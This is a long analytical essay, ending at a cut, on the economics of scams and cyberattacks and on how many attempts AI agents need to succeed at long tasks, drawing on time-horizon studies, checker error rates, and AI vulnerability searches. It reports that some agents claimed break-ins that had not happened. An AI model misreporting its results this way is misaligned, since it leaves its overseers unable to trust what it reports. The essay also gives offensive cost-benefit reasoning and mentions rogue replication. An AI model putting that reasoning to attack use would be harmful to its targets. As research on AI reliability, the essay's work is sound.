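Herley counted the emails that scammers sent but had no figures on which ones earned money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of the argument and offers several other explanations. The first scammers may have been Nigerian, and their friends and relatives copied a letter that had worked. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and it is easier to stage a meeting with a fake government minister in a country where the gang has contacts. Beginners may have no money for anything more elaborate. Successful gangs might even use quite different letters, while the Nigerian ones come mostly from people who rarely catch anyone.

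Scam-baiters answer these emails for sport, to waste the senders' time. In *How to Trick the Guilty and Gullible* (2014), a discussion on the forum 419 Eater, one of them argued that very few scammers were clever enough to put readers off deliberately, and that most were using formats that had worked before and hoping to get lucky.

A scam letter that makes money will be copied more than one that doesn't, even if no one understands why it works. Herley expected attackers to find the best threshold mainly by trial and error. But copying also preserves letters that are merely good enough, so the survival of the Nigerian story doesn't prove that it is the most profitable one.

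Another contributor to the same discussion said that scammers sent several thousand emails to get a dozen or two replies, and would pursue almost any reply, even one that told them to get lost. This is a harder problem for Herley's argument, which requires scammers to be shorter of time than of replies. If the contributor is right, they may have been shorter of replies. A scammer with idle hours loses little by talking to a doubtful prospect and would probably do better with a more convincing letter.

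Some experimental evidence suggests that scammers care whom they are talking to. *Fraudsters target the elderly* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which an automated system answered 296 fraudsters under different invented identities. The profile of an elderly woman drew significantly more engagement than the others. This fits with scammers rationing their effort, but it concerns what they do after somebody replies and provides little evidence about the wording of the first email.

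Wording affects how many people a message deceives. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* tested eight common scam messages and found that between 7% and 63% of people were vulnerable, depending on the message. A proper test of Herley's claim would also require tracking which replies led to payment and how many hours the scammer spent on each, and only scammers have that kind of information.

Ottenheimer objects that Herley's argument is circular in a blog post named after Herley's paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* On this reading, the argument is that Nigerian stories catch some people because some people fall for them, which is like saying that worms catch fish because some fish eat worms.

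If "gullible" only means "likely to answer such an email", then saying that the email attracts the gullible explains nothing. But Herley also makes a testable claim, that a more believable letter would bring more replies and more victims but earn less. If a scammer made more money per hour with a more believable letter, such as one about a Swiss inheritance, Herley would be wrong.

Davi Ottenheimer's other objection is about who the victims are. He and his mother, the anthropologist Harriet Ottenheimer, collected scam emails for seven years and concluded that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, including professors, doctors and bankers. In their account, the victims were confident people with a record of success, and setting the story in Nigeria lured them by appealing to their unrealistic ideas about Africa.

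Herley's formulas can include such victims, since they only require that people who will pay are much more likely to answer than people who won't. Intelligence is not a variable in the formulas, so his description of the victims as the most gullible people on the internet is a separate claim, and a doubtful one. It is also unclear whether the story mainly attracts payers or mainly repels everyone else, and it could do both.

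Most of these objections don't refute the economic point, because it follows from the costs. When each conversation is expensive, a scammer can gain from sending a letter that fewer people answer. The idea that scammers mention Nigeria for this reason is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested it.

### Mass attacks and targeted ones

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, called an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much. In practice it often costs hardly any more. Spam and self-spreading viruses are scalable. In a targeted, or non-scalable, attack, doubling the number of people doubles the cost because each person takes individual effort. Advance-fee fraud combines the two, using the scalable Nigerian email to find people for a non-scalable fraud.

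An attacker who spends time on each target can reach far fewer people than a spammer with the same budget. Herley used Storm's pharmacy campaign as an example, rounding it to 350 million emails and $2,800 in sales, and assumed that sending them had also cost $2,800. At the US minimum wage, the same money would pay for an attacker to spend an hour on each of 386 people.

To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker has to succeed more often, get more from each victim, or both. If victims are worth the same to each, matching the 28 pharmacy sales would be difficult but conceivable, since it would require a success rate of about 7%. The targeted attacker couldn't match Storm's postcard campaign even if every attempt succeeded. At one infection for every 265,000 messages, 350 million postcards would infect about 1,300 computers, and the targeted attacker can only try 386.

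Personal attention does improve the success rate, though not by that much. In a phishing experiment that Herley cites, generic messages fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. At Storm's revenue per message, the same gain for its pharmacy emails would have been worth at most two or three thousandths of a cent per message. Herley concluded that mass attacks had to be entirely automated. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) suggests that AI may have changed this.

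Mass attackers also drive down the price that targeted attackers get for what they steal. When millions of stolen passwords are on sale, each one sells for very little, even if it took an attacker an hour to steal. Mass attackers can respond to falling prices by stealing more, but a targeted attacker's costs stay the same.

Attackers who can make only a few attempts need to go after people who are worth far more than average. This works only if a few people hold much of the value and attackers can identify them from outside. If a targeted attacker reaches a ten-thousandth as many people as a mass attacker but takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, a success rate ten times as high is enough to take the same total. Attacking people of ordinary means is then a waste of effort, even if they are careless with their passwords. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly says that small companies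 have been fairly safe from expert intruders because the few people with the skill had richer targets, and that AI may be eroding this advantage.

### Why so many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users are careless, yet most of them come to little harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of people shared passwords between accounts, but estimates that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year. If everyone's security were only as strong as its weakest link, as people often say, nearly all of these people would have been hacked constantly.

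They argue that the weakest link matters when one attacker is determined to get at one person, but two billion users could not each have their own attacker. Someone who attacks strangers in bulk uses the same method on all of them, so the attacker's profit depends on the average result. A method that works very well on a few people can still lose money on the rest.

The paper's best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a password. If this person has $100 in the bank, the money looks easy to steal for anyone who knows about the dog, but an attacker has to find such people first. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. Only one customer in a million then meets all three conditions, so the average return is $100 divided by a million, or a hundredth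 of a cent per person.

Other attackers can run the same program and get into the same accounts. If 100 of them try it, each can expect to earn a ten-thousandth of a cent per person, about an eightieth of what it cost to hire somebody to send one spam email. The dog owner is safe because too few other people have made the same mistake in a way that a program can find.

The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes the three conditions are unrelated. People who post constantly about their dog may be more likely to use its name as a password, which would make the attack more rewarding. The conclusion could also change if the price of looking people up fell far enough.

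Florêncio and Herley give other reasons why an attack that works in principle may never become common. The accounts may be worth too little on average, as with email accounts that only occasionally give access to a bank account. An easier attack on something equally valuable may be available. The bank may also stop the transfer even if every earlier step succeeds. In a later article, Herley adds that stolen bank passwords are of little use without money mules, people who receive the stolen funds and pass them on by a method that the bank cannot reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so recruiting mules limits the business more than stealing passwords does.

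Careless people can benefit from other people's caution. If everyone except one user chose a strong password, guessing common passwords would stop being worthwhile, and that user would be safer without having done anything. People are also safer when they are careless in different ways. In his 2012 paper, Herley describes a group of viable targets, of whom an attacker would pursue 34%. He then divides them among 20 separate weaknesses, each needing its own attack. With an equally good filter for each weakness, the attacker would pursue less than 2% of them.

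All of this applies to strangers who are after money. Florêncio and Herley leave out attackers who act from jealousy, revenge or curiosity, or who want one particular person's account for its own sake. A former husband, for example, already knows the dog's name without having to search for it.

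## How many attempts does an AI agent need for one success?

Herley's attacker improves the odds by choosing whom to pursue, but an agent that has to finish one particular job can only try again when it fails. Whether the retries are affordable depends on the agent's success rate, which falls as the job gets longer.

### Attempts and money per success

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the earlier ones, and let N be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The agent always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started, with another N attempts to go on average. So

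N = 1 + (1 − p)N,

which gives N = 1/p and explains why the cost per success is C/p. An agent that succeeds 4% of the time at $20 a run needs 25 runs on average and spends $500.

The average number of attempts, 1/p, is a poor guide for anyone with a deadline. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The 4% agent has only a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. To be 95% sure of a success, its operator has to budget $1,480 for 74 attempts. When p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes about three times as many.

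A failed run may cost more than a successful one. Rabanser and colleagues found that identical runs of the same agent used very different amounts of computing, and that newer Claude models took many more actions on hard tasks. If an agent runs for a long time before it fails, the cost of a typical successful run will underestimate C.

### A constant failure rate

The simplest account of how p depends on length comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a reanalysis of METR's early results on 170 tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work, with the work measured by how long a human would take. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through T hours of work, it has a 25% chance of getting through twice as much and a 12.5% chance of getting through three times as much. For a task of length L,

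p = 0.5^(L/T).

T is the 50% time horizon, and it works like a radioactive half-life. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of smaller ones that all had to succeed. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence of this, and as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from their own mistakes. The fit wasn't perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implied an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the data were.

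Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate, so it also squares the average number of attempts needed for one success. If one job takes ten attempts, a job twice as long takes 100.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work. It would therefore succeed 1.6% of the time on a task that takes a person a working month (160 hours), and would need about 61 attempts on average for one success.

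Lengthening the horizon reduces the number of attempts needed for one success much faster than cheaper computing reduces the cost. If the horizon doubled to 54 hours, the number of attempts would fall from 61 to its square root, about eight. At METR's reported pace, the horizon would double in less than four months. Halving the price of an attempt would only halve the cost per success.

### A failure rate that falls

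Within a year Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution from survival analysis. With s as the shape of the curve, it is

p = 0.5^((L/T)^s).

When the shape s is 1, this is Ord's original model. When s is below 1, the failure rate falls as the run goes on. At an s of 0.7, for example, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour falls by about a fifth each time the amount of work it has done doubles. Hamilton found an s below 1 for every model tested. Ord put most of them at around 0.6, with little change as models improved. Humans attempting the same tasks had an s of about 0.37, so their success rate held up better on very long tasks.

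The change makes long tasks look much easier. At a shape of 0.7, the 160-hour task has a success rate of 9% and needs about 11 attempts instead of 61. It needs between seven and eight attempts at a shape of 0.6 and 31 at 0.9. Short tasks look slightly harder because more of the failures come early.

METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic p = 1/(1 + (L/T)^b), where b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost exactly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average success rate then implies 1 + L/T attempts for one success, which increases linearly with task length.

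The table shows 1/p under each curve for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (shape 0.7) | Log-logistic curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 27 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 54 hours | 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 160 hours | 61 | 11 | 6.9 |
| 480 hours | 225,000 | 181 | 19 |
| 2,000 hours | 2 × 10^22 | 1.3 million | 75 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable for a day's work. For a year's work, about 2,000 hours, retrying would make no sense under one curve but would look like a reasonable business expense under another.

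Everything in the table beyond 27 hours is an extrapolation, and we can't tell from the data which column to use. Ord noted that Hamilton's formula and METR's fitted the data about equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but he slightly preferred Hamilton's because it seemed more plausible in advance. The formulas also give different results for very short tasks. The longest task that an agent can do 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's.

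The 27 hours is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines how errors in METR's estimates of human completion times would affect its results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure were off by that much, the 160-hour task would need between six and about 12,700 attempts under a constant failure rate, or between four and 75 under Hamilton's formula.

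AI agents probably have shorter time horizons on ordinary work than on METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs and that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Progress may also be slower on real work. Naam found that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

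Even within the range that METR has measured, difficulty doesn't rise smoothly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily among shorter and longer tasks. None of the three curves has a flat stretch like this, and nobody knows whether there are other flat stretches among tasks that take weeks.

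METR's data compare different tasks, so they don't separate the effect of length from everything else that makes a task hard. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) instead extended its tasks step by step. On its embodied tasks, in which the agent controls a body such as a robot's, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%. The average number of attempts per success, 1/p, therefore rose from about one to 14 for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. These are older models, and the rates are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests small samples, but the decline is too steep to be due to chance.

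### Saving the work already done

The 61 attempts assume that the agent starts again from the beginning each time. If a failure only comes to light at the end, every attempt uses the full 160 hours' worth of work, and one success takes about 9,700 agent-hours. (An agent-hour here is the amount of work a skilled human does in an hour, however quickly the agent does it.)

Suppose instead that the task divides into eight 20-hour parts, and that a person or a program can check each part before the agent continues. Under Ord's model, a 20-hour part succeeds 60% of the time and takes 1.67 attempts on average. The eight parts take about 270 agent-hours in total, a 36th of the original figure.

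The general formula for n equal parts is

L × 2^(L/(nT)).

The task would take about 1,250 agent-hours if split into two parts, 450 if split into four, and 210 if split into 16. Most of the gain comes from the first few checkpoints, since the total can never fall below the 160 hours that the work requires. Once the length of each part is well below the agent's horizon, more checkpoints save little time and add more checking.

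If the failure rate is constant, splitting the task saves work only when each part is checked, because the agent then repeats 20 hours of work after a mistake instead of 160. An agent that went through all eight parts once without checks would still succeed only 1.6% of the time.

Catching mistakes promptly also helps, even without checkpoints. If the agent had to restart from the beginning but always detected each failure immediately, it would need about 2,300 agent-hours, because most failed attempts would end early.

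Under Hamilton's formula, checkpoints save less because whole attempts succeed more often. Retrying the whole task takes about 1,800 agent-hours, compared with about 280 for retrying parts separately. If the failure rate does fall during a run, each fresh start returns the agent to the high initial rate. Without checks or retries, an agent that started fresh on each of the eight parts would finish the task about 1% of the time, while one long run would succeed 9% of the time. Checking and retrying each part more than makes up for this difference.

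Shorter parts may also be easier because a model is more likely to get the same steps right when fewer steps follow them, an effect that none of these formulas includes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next step. The model attempted each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were the same in both versions. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when its chains went from 48 steps to 96.

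Much of the effect seems to come from longer prompts. In a follow-up, Qwen3-8B showed most of the decline when it was given the longer lists of numbers but asked for only 24 answers. An agent that sees only the part it is working on might therefore do better than Ord's formula predicts. But these tests used small models doing artificial sums, and a real project often needs the agent to remember what it decided earlier.

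Checkpoints suit work like software, where an agent can go back to a saved version, but some actions can't be undone. An agent that has sent a suspicious payment request to a bank can't take it back, and the bank may now be watching. Rogue replication would involve many such steps, so the lower figure of 270 hours is a poor guide to it.

### One percent of the time, or one percent of targets

The formula 1/p assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the earlier ones went. An average success rate of 1% can mean that an agent has a 1% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on 1% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

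Suppose every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, whatever the target. A hundred attempts on one target then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose instead that 1% of targets always yield and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only a 1% chance of producing any success, because the other 99 attempts repeat the result of the first.

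An attacker who tries 100 different targets once each has a 63% chance of success in both cases. Spammers and phishers can therefore ignore the distinction, but it matters a lot to an attacker with one specific target or an agent with one specific job to finish.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on 2% of targets and never on the rest, which again gives an average of 1%. Each failure is evidence that the target is one where attempts never succeed, so the chance that another attempt on it will work drops to about 0.5% after one failure, 0.25% after two, and 0.13% after three. If an attempt costs $1 and a success is worth $500, the break-even rate is 0.2%, so the attacker should move on to another target after three failures.

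The same problem affects the attempts in the table above. Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. If so, averaging them makes the failure rate appear to fall, even if it is constant for every task. The easy tasks keep the average success rate up at long lengths, where success on the hard ones is already close to zero.

Zhao showed that this explanation can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever b is 1 or less, and Hamilton's when the shape parameter is 1 or less. With only one run per task, nobody could distinguish the two explanations, however much data they had.

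An average success rate can understate how many attempts a typical task needs. Under the log-logistic curve with b equal to 1, 160-hour tasks succeed 14% of the time on average. If each task has its own constant failure rate, about one task in nine succeeds more than half the time and pulls the average up. The median task succeeds only 1.6% of the time and needs 61 attempts, the same number as in Ord's original model.

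Seven attempts at each task would then solve 34% of the tasks, compared with 66% if they were all equally hard. A hundred attempts would solve 57%, rather than nearly all of them. The average number of attempts per success would be infinite, because the hardest tasks need so many. Calculating 1/p from an average success rate greatly underestimates the number of attempts that most of the tasks would need.

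### What happens when AIs try again

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent would often succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. It would get the same result on every run of a task if each task were either easy or hopeless.

Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that METR's runs are independent "certainly wrong". According to Zhao, they found that all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The 60% should already include the inevitable agreement from trivial tasks and very weak models in METR's collection.

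Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This four-run horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If agents always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest, the two horizons would be the same. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the four-run horizon would be about five times shorter on the log-logistic curve with b equal to 1. METR's results are not close to either extreme.

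If each task had a constant failure rate, but the rate differed between tasks, the four-run horizon would be exactly a quarter as long. The measured gap is smaller, so tasks may differ even more than that explanation requires. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit appears to show. But the conclusion holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own, and in the arithmetic experiment they weren't. The evidence that runs agree is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they do.

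*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question many times, found a similar mixture. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed essentially all of them. If the model had always fixed some bugs and never fixed the others, the extra attempts would have added nothing.

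Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula (1 − p)^k predicts. The average over many problems shrinks much more slowly because a few problems have extremely low success rates. This suggests that attempts at the same problem can be fairly independent, and that retrying helps less than expected mainly because success rates vary so much between problems. These studies also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which leaves out the work of finding the right one.

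Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models as agents, all released between early 2024 and late 2025. They ran each model five times on each of 165 research and file-handling tasks from a collection called GAIA and 26 simulated customer service requests. Agents often solved a task on some runs but failed it on others, and scores for outcome consistency ranged from about 30% to 75%.

Those scores measure how consistent an agent's results are, not how often it succeeds. With five runs, Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives a task a score of 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail, and −0.25 if the results are mixed. An agent that failed every run of every task would therefore score 100%. An average score of 30% means that the results were mixed on about 56% of tasks.

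A low consistency score is good for somebody who needs only one success, because mixed results show that the agent can do the task, and a few more attempts will probably be enough. Retrying is less promising when all five runs have failed, but the agent may still be able to do the task. An agent with a 20% success rate would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

The Princeton results may understate how much retrying can help. Where they could, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. That makes sense for measuring reliability, but an attacker hoping for a lucky run would want more variety. Rewording the instructions could provide some, because it changed many models' success rates even when the meaning stayed the same. Larger models were also often less consistent than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers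 suggested that larger models know more ways to solve a task, which would make their repeated attempts more useful to someone who can keep the one that works.

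## What does it cost to find the attempts that worked?

To keep the attempt that worked, you have to identify it. The spammers in the Storm experiment could do this without examining their nearly 350 million pharmacy messages, because buyers came to the website and tried to pay. Finding the 28 orders by looking at each message for one second would have taken 11 years without a break.

Few AI agents produce such a clear signal. An agent that writes a program or a security report produces output whether or not it succeeds, and its failures can look much like its successes. A false success is an attempt that looks successful, or that the agent reports as successful, but isn't. Wiz Research and Irregular's agents tended to report false successes when there was no hidden string to confirm a real break-in.

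False successes waste an AI user's time and money, much as false positives waste the time and money of Herley's attacker, and both become a bigger problem as real successes become rarer. A scammer chooses whom to pursue before the expensive work begins, and usually learns which choices were mistakes because no money arrives, whereas someone checking an AI's results sorts them after the work is done and may never discover that one of them is wrong.

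The losses from a wrong choice also differ. A scammer who picks the wrong person loses the cost of an attempt, while a company that installs a faulty program because it passed a few tests could lose far more than the program cost to write.

### Paying people to check

Suppose an agent takes 80 actions to do an hour's worth of human work, and each action costs 22 cents, for a running cost of $17.60. If a reviewer paid $150 an hour spends a fifth as long on each attempt as a person would take to do the task, review adds $30, which is 63% of the combined cost. Review's share is 46% if the reviewer spends a tenth as long and 72% if they spend three-tenths as long. The success rate doesn't change these shares as long as failed attempts cost as much to run and review as successful ones.

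Cheaper computing therefore has a limited effect on the total cost. If the price of an action fell from 22 cents to 2 cents, the total would fall by only about a third, and review would make up 95% of what remained.

Even if computing were free, retrying wouldn't always be worthwhile, because someone has to review the attempts. When each review takes a fifth as long as the task, reviewing five attempts takes as long as doing the task. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would need between seven and 61 attempts at a 160-hour task, depending on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so paying someone the reviewer's wage to do the task would be cheaper.

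These assumptions are rather unfavorable to the agent, because a reviewer can often reject an attempt within minutes. If a program won't start, for example, nobody needs to read it line by line. Attempts that look right take longer to review, but a cheaper check can filter out some of them before a person sees them.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The cheaper check might be a set of software tests or another AI model. Suppose it accepts a share t of the real successes and a share f of the failures. Real successes that pass then make up p·t of all attempts, and failures that pass make up (1 − p)·f. The share of accepted results that are real is

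p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts with a checker that accepts 95% of real successes and 5% of failures.

| Success rate | Results accepted | Real successes among them | Share that are real | Results to inspect per real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9.5 | 2% | 54 |
| 0.01% | 501 | 0.95 | 0.2% | 527 |

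The number of accepted results hardly changes across the last three rows, because nearly all of those results are failures accepted by mistake. Someone who saw only the accepted results might not notice that the agent had become ten times worse.

If each attempt costs $1 and a person spends an hour, at $100, inspecting each result the checker accepts, a real success costs about $726 at a 1% success rate. Only $105 of that is for attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the cost rises to about $6,400, of which $5,360 is for inspection. The checker is still well worth having, since inspecting every result at a 1% success rate would cost $10,100 per success.

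When attempts are cheap and inspection is expensive, a stricter checker can save money even if it rejects real successes. Suppose it accepts only half of them but lets through just one failure in 1,000. At a 1% success rate, 83% of the results it accepts are real successes. Finding each one takes 200 attempts instead of 105, but the total cost falls from $726 to about $320 because there are fewer failures to inspect.

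A second check as accurate as the first would raise the share of passing attempts that really worked from 16% to 78%, but only if the two checks' mistakes were independent. Two copies of the same AI model are unlikely to meet that condition, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Retrying until something passes

An agent can also use the checker to decide when to stop, retrying until a result passes. If every attempt at a task has the same success rate, the formula gives the chance that the passing result is correct. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so allowing more of them raises the chance that some result will pass, but not the chance that a passing result is correct.

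Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two collections of short programming exercises. Each exercise came with standard unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. With each model, they generated at least 200 solutions per exercise in one collection and 50 in the other. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the solutions that passed the standard tests. One false success was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

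Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For several of them, even a solution that had passed the standard tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could make them as accurate as that one attempt. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would have reduced it.

More attempts can also make the results worse. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 1% success rate. The checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer is worth $1, and a wrong one that passes costs $4. With one attempt at each task, the agent gains an average of about 35 cents per task. If it retries each task until an answer passes, it loses an average of about $1.09 per task, even if the attempts are free. The easy tasks pass almost immediately,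 so most retries are on hard ones, where 83% of the answers that pass are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they examined. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. For some models, false successes increased only slowly with more attempts, and the best number for these was much higher when wrong answers did little harm.

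The models are old and the exercises were simple, so these numbers are weak evidence about current agents. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts failures. It disappears if the checker never accepts a failure, as with programs that verify mathematical proofs. It also matters less to a thief than to a company, because a thief whose agent wrongly reports a successful theft usually loses only some time and soon notices that no money has arrived.

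### Searching for software flaws

Searches for security flaws provide some of the best evidence on how much work checking takes, because researchers have published both their correct reports and their false ones. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux code containing a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing in 66, and made 28 false reports, so about 22% of its reports were correct. (The counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.)

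With about 12,000 lines of code, only one run in 100 found the same flaw. But the other reports included a real flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at around 1 to 50, and found the new flaw only by reading through the reports.

Some reports from the first experiment also showed that Heelan's own proposed fix was inadequate. Heelan admitted that, with so many false reports, someone relying on the tool might not have read each one carefully enough to notice. An agent's success can therefore be missed. Replying to a reader, Heelan said it wouldn't matter if 99% of the output were nonsense, as long as there was some way to filter it.

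Theft from smart contracts comes close to that ideal. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents on simulated copies of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. An attempt counted as a success if the agent's balance had risen by a set amount at the end, so nobody had to read the agent's reports to check whether it had worked.

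OpenAI's GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, at $1.22 per attempt and $3,476 in total. It succeeded on two, which were worth $3,694 together. On average, each success cost $1,738 to find and earned $1,847, a profit of $109. The search was narrowly profitable because its success rate, one in 1,425, was slightly above the break-even rate of one in 1,514.

The profit came to less than 8 cents per contract. If a person paid $60 an hour had spent five seconds checking each result, the search would have lost money. The margin was also uncertain because it depended on two successes. At the same underlying success rate, another search of this size would have about a 14% chance of finding nothing.

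Almost all of the $3,476 went on contracts where the agent found nothing, even though the researchers had chosen their targets beforehand. They had narrowed down 9.4 million contracts with cheap filters, the last of which removed any with less than $1,000 available to trade. Without that last filter, searching the remaining 23,500 contracts would have cost about $28,700, and the additional ones would have had little to steal. A thief in this position needs a good way to choose targets but barely needs a way to check results. Xiao and colleagues expected the cost per success to fall sharply as models improved and used less computing, so the 2025 margin is probably out of date.

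Anthropic's larger searches also had an automatic check. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. They pointed out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. The whole batch cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen less serious findings, so the average cost per finding was probably around $500.

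The researchers checked the results with a tool that detects when a program misuses its memory. They had not yet encountered a false report in a search of the video software FFmpeg that cost about $10,000. Earlier, an older model's 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser had all been correct. But the researchers had concentrated on memory errors partly because these were easy to verify. The results are therefore weak evidence of how reliable reports would be for flaws that no tool can confirm automatically, such as a mistake in deciding who may see a file.

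The tool also couldn't show whether a flaw was serious. The researchers asked another copy of the model whether each report was "real and interesting", and then paid security contractors to check the reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of the first 198 reports.

Later results were less favorable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 findings in open-source software by May 2026 and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People had carefully checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model had estimated. The false success rate was therefore about 9% if any real flaw counts as a success, or about 38% if the flaw must also be as serious as estimated.

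By then, Anthropic said, progress was limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. Some software maintainers had asked it to report them more slowly. Of an estimated 530 serious flaws it had disclosed, 75 had been patched, although many of the others were still within the usual 90-day period.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public record about five months into the project. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. Among findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, so those successful attempts were worth very little by the time anyone had checked and passed on the results.

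Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than maintainers had fixed (202). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because withdrawing a report is usually quicker than fixing a flaw, and more than 2,000 of the 2,736 findings in the record were still waiting for an outcome. The withdrawn findings were 9% of the record, about what a 91% accuracy rate would produce.

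### Leaving the checking to curl

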